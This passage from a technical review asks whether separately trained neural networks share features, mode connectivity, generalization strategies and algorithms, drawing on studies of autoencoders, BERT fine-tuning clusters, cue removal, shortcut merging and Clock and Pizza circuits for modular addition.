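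The other problem is that good reconstruction may not require shared features. As a baseline, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance. It reconstructed the noise about as well as the rotated activations from another model, even though noise contains no features of text. Aligning the strongest directions of two networks might therefore be enough to produce the improvement. A more convincing test would check whether individual autoencoder features activate on the same tokens in both models after the rotation.

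Autoencoders are also an unreliable measure. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with different random seeds learn different features from the same activations. So when the features found in two networks differ, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. A fair comparison would also train two autoencoders on a single network, because their agreement is roughly the most we could expect between two networks.

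### Are the units clean after all?

Much of the interest in autoencoders comes from the belief that units are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual units aren't a natural way for humans to understand a network, because so many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward units describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

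Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the units in the original last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new one. Cammarata also looked at "neuron poles", where a unit that can be positive or negative has one pole for each sign. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, preliminary checks suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

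Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of expert unit activations to zero on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most units had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Written descriptions of the units were enough to distinguish passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy.

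One model may not be typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the units that each of 23 open models needed per token when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more units but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. This counts against the idea that a handful of units explains each prediction in a large model. inneratom-ai didn't test whether the units have clear functions and has yet to check the 90% figure.

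*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) judges units by what they contribute instead of what activates them. A feed-forward unit always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a unit's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, which fits the use of one rotation for the whole stream.

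### What clean units would mean for matching

If superposition is common, a low correlation between matched units is weak evidence about whether two networks share features, because the same features can be spread over the units in many ways. Low correlations are better evidence that the networks differ if most units each represent one clear feature, because superposition is then much less likely to explain them.

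But clean units in one network don't guarantee matching units in another. In the French and code example, each of the four poles in each network has exactly one job, so both networks are perfectly clean by Cammarata's measure, yet their units correlate at only 0.5. Matching poles instead of units would solve this problem, since each pole in A has an almost exact counterpart in B. It wouldn't help much with GPT-2, whose units can hardly go below zero. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1.3% of the units in GPT2-medium recur across seeds by their standard, so if most of its units have one clear job, few of those jobs have a close counterpart in a single unit of a network trained from another seed.

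Cammarata's account of how units develop suggests why unit matching can miss shared features. A small network might have one unit for cars, and a larger one might have separate units for many kinds of car. Two runs could divide cars up differently, so that each unit would be easy to interpret but have no exact match in the other run. A method that can match several units to one would then do better than a permutation. Units also come to detect related features during training. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If units in two runs start with the same main feature but add different related ones, their correlation will fall. Comparing only strong activations might reveal more of the overlap, particularly since Tigges and colleagues found that units have most of their effect when they activate strongly.

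This would also change how we interpret the shrinking share of matched units in larger models. Dravid and colleagues explained that features compete for a limited number of units, so most units end up representing mixtures of features. On Cammarata's account, the unmatched units could instead be clean units that divide the same subject matter differently.

The work on output vectors suggests that units could also be matched by the words they promote. Two units might promote the same word in response to somewhat different inputs, and activation matching would underrate their similarity. Weight matching does consider a unit's outgoing weights, but in a transformer those weights are expressed in the coordinates of the residual stream, so they can be compared across networks only after a rotation has aligned the two streams. Matching hidden units by their weights would therefore depend on getting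 the rotation right even if each unit represented a single feature.

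## Do connected networks generalize in the same way?

If connected networks share their features and use them in the same way, they should also generalize in the same way. But researchers normally measure loss barriers on inputs that resemble the training data, and two networks can do equally well on those inputs while following different rules. The difference shows only on inputs where the rules give different answers. Two papers, one on text and one on images, found that barriers often separate networks that follow different rules. Separate evidence is needed to show that networks with no barrier between them follow the same rules.

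### Two groups of BERT models

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and their fine-tuning differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

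"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that relies on word overlap will accept both conclusions, because all three sentences share their main words. HANS is a diagnostic test with many pairs of this kind. The models were all about 84% accurate on MNLI, but their accuracy varied widely on the HANS pairs where the second sentence reuses the first one's words but doesn't follow from it.

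Juneja and colleagues then took the five best and five worst models on this part of HANS and averaged their weights in pairs, in varying proportions. Two good models connected well, as did two bad ones, but the MNLI loss usually rose between a good model and a bad one. They measured this rise, or barrier, on ordinary MNLI examples, so a barrier on familiar inputs was informative about how the models behaved on unfamiliar ones.

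### The convexity gap

To sort all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure of how badly any two of them connect. The loss barrier can miss a bump in the middle of the line if the loss first falls. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points between two models are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss never exceeds 0.5, so the barrier is zero. But the second and fourth points are separated by a bump of 0.1. The convexity gap catches this by taking the highest barrier on any part of the line:

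$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\sup_{\gamma,\beta\in[0,1]}B\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\ \beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big),$$

where $B$ is the loss barrier as Entezari and colleagues define it. In the example, the convexity gap is 0.1.

They treated the gaps as distances and applied spectral clustering, which places models with small gaps between them close together in an abstract space, then groups nearby models. On MNLI, this produced two clusters, the smaller with 12 models. They repeated the analysis for two other tasks, QQP and CoLA. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and the diagnostic test, PAWS, contains questions with rearranged words, such as one about converting dollars to euros and another about converting euros to dollars. In CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and the diagnostic sentences come from different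 linguistics papers. The table gives the average score in each cluster, and the last column gives the difference divided by the standard deviation within the larger cluster.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 |
| HANS word overlap, accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
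| PAWS, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA, correlation with correct labels | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| CoLA diagnostic, correlation with correct labels | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

The clearest result is on HANS, where all 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average. A model's position relative to the two cluster centers also predicted its HANS accuracy. The absolute correlation was 0.65 when the researchers measured each convexity gap on 256 examples, and it was stronger with 512. It was only 0.49 when they used the ordinary loss barrier instead.

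Even the better cluster got about 70% of these HANS examples wrong, so it did not generalize well. Juneja and colleagues argue that it relies on a different shortcut, based on syntax. Its models tend to accept any complete phrase or clause from the first sentence as true, which fails for sentences such as "Unless the dog barked, the cat slept". The smaller cluster did better on these sentences, which the researchers take as a sign that its models ignore syntax and treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. These descriptions of the clusters are only approximate, since a rule based on word overlap alone should also fail on this example, where "The dog barked" repeats words from the longer sentence.

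The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. On QQP, the clusters differ by only about one point on PAWS but much more clearly on ordinary QQP questions. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word order may not be what distinguishes the clusters. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contains only one of the 48 models.

### What separates the clusters

These models are an unusual test of whether networks learn the same features, because they all started with the features of the same pretrained BERT. Fine-tuning changes some of those features, but two fine-tuned copies probably still share most of them. A barrier between two copies may therefore reflect how they use their features rather than which features they have.

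Unit order probably doesn't explain the barriers either. The main comparisons didn't reorder units, since units in the same position start out identical. When Juneja and colleagues tried the matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, the best match they found left the units in place, though they note that a better permutation might exist.

The clusters also seem stable. As fine-tuning on QQP continued, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but models near either center moved further into their cluster. More training therefore doesn't reliably correct a poor strategy.

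But the link between connectivity and strategy depends on the setup. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters, even though the barriers between its fine-tuned copies were about as high as BERT's. Training BERT's final layer by itself before fine-tuning the rest also removed most of the clustering. Clusters based on the distance between models' weights were about as predictive as those based on the convexity gap, so connectivity may partly reflect how far apart the models moved during training.

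Juneja and colleagues contrasted their results with image classification, where earlier work suggested that training always finds the same basin once units are aligned. But image models can also split into groups that generalize differently. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models to judge whether two shapes are the same. In two of the best setups, most of the five runs generalized well to three unfamiliar sets of images, while one or two did much worse on all three. The runs differed only in the order of their training data. A useful next step would be to check whether a barrier separates the two groups.

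### Networks trained with and without a cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, approached the same question by controlling what the networks learned. They describe each image by a set of independent attributes, such as the object's shape and the background. To test whether a network relies on an attribute, they change that attribute at random and leave the others alone. Let $\mathcal D$ be the original data and $\mathcal D_i$ the data after attribute $i$ has changed. A network $\theta$ is invariant to the attribute if

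$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(\theta;\mathcal D_i)=\mathcal L(\theta;\mathcal D),$$

where the average is over the random changes. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same attributes. A network that recognizes cows by their shape and one that recognizes them by the grass behind them are therefore dissimilar, even if both classify every training image correctly.

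In their experiments, the attribute was an artificial cue. For one dataset, they added a 3-by-3-pixel box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the image's class. For another, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing whose class indicated the correct label. Networks readily learn such cues. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks with and without the cues, then tested them on images with the correct cue, no cue, a random cue, or the correct cue on the wrong image.

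They first looked for curved paths of low loss between a network that used the cue and one that didn't. A quadratic path has the form

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\theta_{12}+t^2\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_{12}$ is an extra set of weights, trained to keep the loss low all along the curve. Such paths were easy to find. But the networks along them responded differently to altered images, so a low-loss curve can lead from one mechanism to another.

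A curved path doesn't guarantee that a mechanism present at both ends survives in between. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with networks that contained a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. They copied each network and reordered the copy's units to match the original as badly as possible. Both ends still computed the same function, including the backdoor. When they trained a curve between the two on a small set of clean images, the networks near the middle had low loss on clean images but much higher loss on the attacker's images, and they used this to remove backdoors.

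However, Lubana and colleagues found no linear path of low loss between networks that relied on the cue and networks that didn't, even after activation matching.

This result needs a control, because aligned ResNet-18s of standard width merge poorly without Jordan and colleagues' correction, even when both were trained on the same data. Lubana and colleagues don't include that correction in the procedure they describe, so the cue may not account for all of the barrier they found. Isolating the cue's effect would require comparing these pairs with pairs whose two networks use the same mechanism, with all pairs aligned and corrected in the same way.

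Their fine-tuning experiments avoid part of this problem because each fine-tuned network starts from the weights of the network it is compared with. They took networks that relied on the cue and trained them further on images without it. With a small learning rate, a network usually stayed linearly connected to its original version and kept relying on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two versions and the network stopped relying on the cue. When the cue had predicted the class perfectly in the original training, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and changed the network's behaviour, because the network had learned nothing else it could use.

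### Creating a barrier on purpose

These results suggested a way to make a network drop a bad habit. Connectivity-based fine-tuning deliberately moves the network to a place from which no low-loss straight line leads back to the original. Lubana and colleagues start with a network $\theta_C$ that relies on the cue and use 2,500 clean images to minimize

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb E_t\big|1-\mathcal L_{\text{cue}}(\theta_t)\big|+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar h_k^{\text{cue}}-\bar h_k^{\text{clean}}\big\rVert^2 .$$

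The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second term creates a barrier by pushing the loss towards 1 at $\theta_t$, a random point on the line between $\theta$ and $\theta_C$, usually near the middle. The third term pulls together the average activations in the last hidden layer, $\bar h_k$, for images of class $k$ with and without the cue. $K$ is the number of classes.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. In the original training, 70% of the images had the cue. The last column instead gives the percentage of answers that follow the cue when it disagrees with the image. A network that ignores the cue should score the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last.

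| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Cue on the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Last layer only | 70.9 | 95.8 | 29.9 | 65.8 |
| Connectivity-based | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| Connectivity-based, without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the network relying on the cue even though it did well on clean images. The full method nearly removed that reliance. On CIFAR-10 the third term accounted for much of the reduction, but on CIFAR-100 the barrier term was essential. Removing it raised the share of answers that followed the cue on mismatched images from 21.2% to 88.9%. The method was less successful when 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images had the cue, with 46% of answers still following it.

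A barrier alone doesn't determine what the new mechanism will be. For the images joined to clothing, removing the third term gave networks that were less accurate with the correct cue (28.2%) than without the cue (74.6%). The barrier term also doesn't account for unit order, so in principle a network could satisfy it by rearranging its units without changing its behaviour, though gradient descent evidently didn't do this here.

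### Which way the implication runs

Lubana and colleagues conjecture from these experiments that if two trained networks can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as unit order, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) reports this as already shown, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, correctly presents it as a conjecture.

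Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't support the inference from averaging to shared features. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that mechanistically similar networks can be connected, but the inference depends on the converse, that connected networks are mechanistically similar.

The converse is false in general. Suppose every training input consists of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal, and the task is to output that number. Network A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and network B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. A weighted average of the two computes

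$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2\big),$$

which is correct for every training input, so the barrier is zero. On the training data, the two units even have a correlation of 1. But A ignores changes to $x_2$ and B ignores changes to $x_1$. Given the input (1, 0), A outputs 1, B outputs 0, and the network halfway between them outputs 0.5.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception but consider it mainly theoretical. They argue that if two cues are equally easy to use, ordinary training will make a network use both. In this example, gradient descent from weights of zero would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal weight, so two separate runs would agree.

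The two hand-built networks from *Git Re-Basin* are mechanistically similar, but no reordering of their units connects them. The conjecture concerns networks found by training, so this pair doesn't refute it.

### A theorem for one hidden layer

The proof in Lubana and colleagues' appendix concerns the converse. It starts with two networks that rely on attributes of different complexity and concludes that no permutation connects them. An attribute is simple if a single threshold separates the classes, and complex if the classes alternate over several intervals.

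The proof considers networks with one hidden layer whose output is the plain average of their ReLU units. It assumes that the loss is zero everywhere on the line between two such networks, so the output for each training input must stay constant along the line. As $\alpha$ changes, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit's output either follows a straight line or bends upward where the unit switches on or off. No unit's output can bend downward to offset an upward bend, so the average can stay constant only if no unit switches. Paired units must therefore be active for the same training inputs. According to the argument, networks that rely on attributes of different complexity activate their units in different patterns, so they can't be connected.

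Experiments with 512 hidden units were consistent with this. Two networks that both relied on the complex attribute, trained from different random starts, connected after permutation, but a network that relied on the simple attribute did not connect to one that relied on the complex attribute. Few other tests of mechanism use networks that are both separately trained and permuted. The results support a limited version of the converse, that connected networks in this setting rely on attributes of similar complexity.

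That is much weaker than sharing features, since different attributes, such as cat ears and cat tails, might be equally complex. The proof also assumes that every unit has the same positive output weight. With negative weights, which ordinary networks have, an upward bend in one unit can cancel a downward bend in another. If all the units are active for every training input, as in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the condition holds whatever the units respond to.

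### Shortcuts that disappear in the average

Trained networks can also connect while relying on different cues. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, and planted a different shortcut in each copy's training data. In one shortcut, the order of two special tokens indicated the answer. In another, the answer depended on which of the two appeared with a third. Each copy learned its own shortcut and the real task.

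Averages of two such copies stayed accurate on ordinary reviews all along the line between them, and were sometimes more accurate than both originals. But about halfway along, neither shortcut worked. A shortcut that both copies shared survived with a small drop in accuracy. Averaging six copies with six different shortcuts removed nearly all of the shortcuts.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, found the same pattern in images. They pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 to 61.3% accuracy, then trained one copy on images with a colored patch in one corner and another on images with a patch of gray noise in the opposite corner. Each patch indicated the class and appeared on half the training images. Each copy exceeded 98.5% accuracy on images with its own patch. Along the line between the copies' weights,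 accuracy on images without patches barely changed, but the ability to use either patch fell sharply.

These pairs are mechanistically dissimilar by Lubana and colleagues' definition, yet they are connected on ordinary inputs, at least as measured by accuracy. Lubana and colleagues' argument that training will pick up every equally simple cue doesn't apply here, because each copy saw only its own cue. But the copies started from the same pretrained network and presumably share most of the features they use on ordinary inputs. These experiments therefore refute the claim that connected networks share all their features, though they may still share most of them.

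The same experiments suggest a stricter test. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically connected along a path if the loss stays low on every altered version of the data as well as on the original. This test detects the planted shortcuts, which the usual one would miss. A researcher could align two separately trained networks, choose unusual inputs that both handle well, and measure the loss barrier between the networks on those inputs. But networks that merely run side by side could still pass, whatever features they use.

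### Behaviour and internal features

"Mechanism" in this work refers to how a network responds when its inputs change, not directly to its units or activations. Of the five senses of "the same" listed earlier, sharing a mechanism is closest to having the same outputs over a wider range of inputs. It is a weaker condition, though, because two networks can ignore the same attributes and still misclassify different pictures.

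The result also depends on which attributes researchers change. If they vary only shape and background, a network that recognizes cats by their ears and one that recognizes them by their tails count as mechanistically similar. Changing ears and tails separately would distinguish them. But no set of changes to the input could distinguish Braun and colleagues' linear networks, because they compute the same function, though with very different hidden activations.

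Internal differences that hardly affect a network's current behaviour can matter after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers from different seeds on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, so the models had to infer the map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to compute angles between pairs of cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. They tested the models on examples that mixed the two regions.

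The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to imitate a good one before fine-tuning. Imitating its predictions on pretraining text brought the models' outputs closer together but left accuracy on the mixed examples at about 7%. Imitating its internal activations, and continuing to do so during fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 27% and 28%. Networks can therefore behave almost the same way on their training data and still differ internally in ways that affect what they can learn next.

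### Networks from different starts

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) distinguishes two situations in which linear connectivity is common: when networks share their early training, and when someone has aligned their units. Nearly all the evidence linking connectivity to generalization comes from networks that share their early training. That evidence may not apply to separately trained networks, where a good alignment has to be found first and a barrier may only mean that the search for one failed.

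Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) provide a partial comparison in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. They trained copies of one starting network on separate halves of CIFAR-10, under conditions that kept the copies connected, and compared them with networks trained from different starts, which had barriers between them. For ResNets, connected pairs predicted the same wrong class on 19.7% of test images, against 10.5% for pairs from different starts. The connected networks' lower accuracy explains only part of this gap, because when both networks in a pair were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class about 81% of the time for connected pairs and 56% for the others. The figures for VGG networks were similar.

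Connected networks therefore make more similar mistakes, at least on ordinary test images. But the connected group shared a starting point and included averages of the copies, and either would make errors more alike. The unconnected networks weren't permuted, so the experiment can't show whether low barriers after alignment would also predict similar errors. Alignment doesn't change either network's answers, so two networks that disagree on 10% of images will still disagree on the same images, however low the barrier becomes.

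Hepburn and colleagues also found that whether a barrier appears can depend on the data used to measure it. For fully connected networks trained from different starts on the same half of CIFAR-10, the loss on the training images rose clearly between the networks. On test images the loss was nearly flat, because the original networks had overfitted and already had a high test loss. In another case, averaging networks with no barrier in test loss reduced accuracy by about 16%.

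A direct test would need many separately trained networks that perform alike on familiar inputs but generalize differently, such as Yang and Park's 278 models. Those models are transformers, so aligning them would require rotating the residual stream as well as permuting units. If the models that generalize well then connected to each other but not to those that generalize poorly, the barrier would be informative about generalization even without a shared starting point. If they connected equally well to both, a low barrier after alignment would be a poor guide to how two networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

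## Do separate networks learn the same algorithm?

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still reach it in different ways, so tests of behaviour can't show whether they use the same algorithm. For a few small networks, researchers have worked out the algorithm from the weights. Training runs that differ only in their random seed often produce networks that follow the same general plan with different components, and permutation alignment can't detect that kind of agreement.

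### Universal features and universal circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known statement of the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Their main example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved lines at a particular orientation. They gave seven kinds of evidence that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. For example, images optimized to activate these units contain curves, and a curve-detecting circuit whose weights the researchers set by hand behaved much like the original. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet.

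Finding the same detector in four networks is evidence for universal features, but evidence for universal circuits would require analogous features in several layers of each network, connected by the same pattern of weights. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They suggested that researchers could compile a periodic table of visual features if the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, but would have to concentrate on a handful of important models if it were mostly false.

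### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is a convenient test because its solutions can be written down exactly. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p=12$, this is the arithmetic of a clock: 10 plus 3 is 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this task used sines and cosines:

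1. Choose a whole number $k$, the frequency, and let $w=2\pi k/p$. Place each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$.
2. Combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder.

If $p$ is prime, any single frequency from 1 to $p-1$ gives the correct answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With $p=59$, the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up 0.994. Networks usually add the scores from several frequencies, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. With the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the runner-up 1.94.

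The second step needs products such as $\cos wa\cos wb$, but a unit can only add its inputs. ReLU makes up for this. With $x=wa$ and $y=wb$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos x+\cos y)=\frac{4}{\pi^2}+\frac{\cos x+\cos y}{2}+\frac{8}{3\pi^2}\big[\cos(x+y)+\cos(x-y)\big]+\dots,$$

where the omitted terms are smaller. The useful term is $\cos(x+y)$, and many units together can isolate it. Let unit $i$ shift the two angles by phases $\varphi_i$ and $\psi_i$, so that it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(x+\varphi_i)+\cos(y+\psi_i))$, and give it the outgoing weight $\cos(wc+\varphi_i+\psi_i)$ for answer $c$. If the phases are random and independent, all the other terms average out over many units, leaving a score proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$.

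*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this construction works for any odd prime $p$ and any choice of nonzero frequencies, with probability approaching 1 as the network gets wider. The task itself therefore does not bias training toward any particular frequency.

### The same family, different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this account to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation.

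In their proposed algorithm, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it is largest here when $c$ is correct. For rotations it equals $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the same as the earlier score except for a factor of two.

They tested this on a network trained to combine shuffles of five objects. Of its 128 hidden units, 119 worked with one representation, 7 with another, and 2 were always inactive. Replacing the hidden units with the matrix entries that the algorithm predicts lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the product for the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. In networks that added modulo 113, terms that depend on $a$ and $b$ together, such as $\cos w(a+b)$, made up about 12% of the variance of the hidden activations.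 The ReLU formula above predicts about 11%.

Chughtai and colleagues then examined seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. The algorithm fitted every network, but the representations differed between seeds. They also trained 50 networks on shuffles of five objects. Most used two representations and some used more, and which ones they used varied between networks. They call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every run.

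Others dispute what the shared principle is. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found no evidence that such networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. It argues that they instead track cosets, equal-sized blocks of a group such as the even and odd numbers in addition modulo 6. Most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits this account just as well. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes yet another circuit and uses it to prove lower bounds on the networks' performance. This is a demanding check because a vague or mistaken explanation wouldn't yield a useful bound. There is good evidence that these networks have something in common, but researchers have described it in at least three ways.

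### Two networks with different frequencies

Suppose network A adds modulo 59 with frequency 1, while network B uses frequency 2. Both have one hidden layer of units like those described above, with random phases.

Before ReLU, a unit in A computes $\cos(\theta a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta b+\psi)$, where $\theta=2\pi/59$. A unit in B computes the same expression with $2\theta$ in place of $\theta$. The correlation between these sums over all 59 × 59 input pairs is exactly zero, whatever the phases, because products of cosines with different frequencies average to zero over whole cycles. ReLU adds weak overtones at multiples of each frequency, but the correlation can't exceed about 0.09, so no permutation can pair the units well. CKA and linear maps don't help either, since both score zero on the sums before ReLU.

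But the same description of the algorithm fits both networks. B's frequency is twice A's, which has the same effect as doubling the number, so B treats 5 exactly as A treats 10. The order around A's circle begins 0, 1, 2, 3, and the order around B's begins 0, 30, 1, 31. Addition works on both circles because doubling preserves it, since $2a+2b = 2(a+b)$.

We would have to relabel the inputs and outputs to turn network A into network B. Permutation alignment reorders only the hidden units, so it can't detect that the two networks work the same way.

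The two networks might still merge well if each has enough idle units for both to run side by side in the merged network. A low barrier would be no better evidence about the algorithm than the failure to match units.

Separate training runs can easily end up in this situation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which several frequencies compete within each unit, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

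### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also differ in how they use the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that added modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities computed from its inputs. The other had constant attention weights, so it could only add the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ before the ReLU layer. Both networks placed the numbers on circles.

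Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the procedure Nanda and colleagues had found, which they called the Clock. The other network used what they called the Pizza. It takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle,

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. The score for answer $c$ is approximately

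$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Unlike the Clock's score, this score depends on the difference between the inputs. If the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center and the score is zero for every answer. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. The Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% accurate when they kept three, with the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 from the earlier example. The Clock network was 100% accurate with three circles.

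The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores for each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also measured distance irrelevance, which is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. As they gradually changed constant attention to ordinary attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later.

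These networks differed in design as well as seed, so the result doesn't show that identical training setups commonly produce both procedures. Many networks also fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' algorithms for later study.

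### One abstract algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these procedures are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, a remainder of 3 after division by 7 narrows down the candidates, and a remainder of 10 after division by 13 leaves only the number 10.

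A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. A unit is active when the correct answer lies in a certain stretch of that frequency's circle. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so combining a few frequencies singles out the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to their bound, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than 10% of its own score when the modulus is 59, and eight are enough for a modulus 100 times larger.

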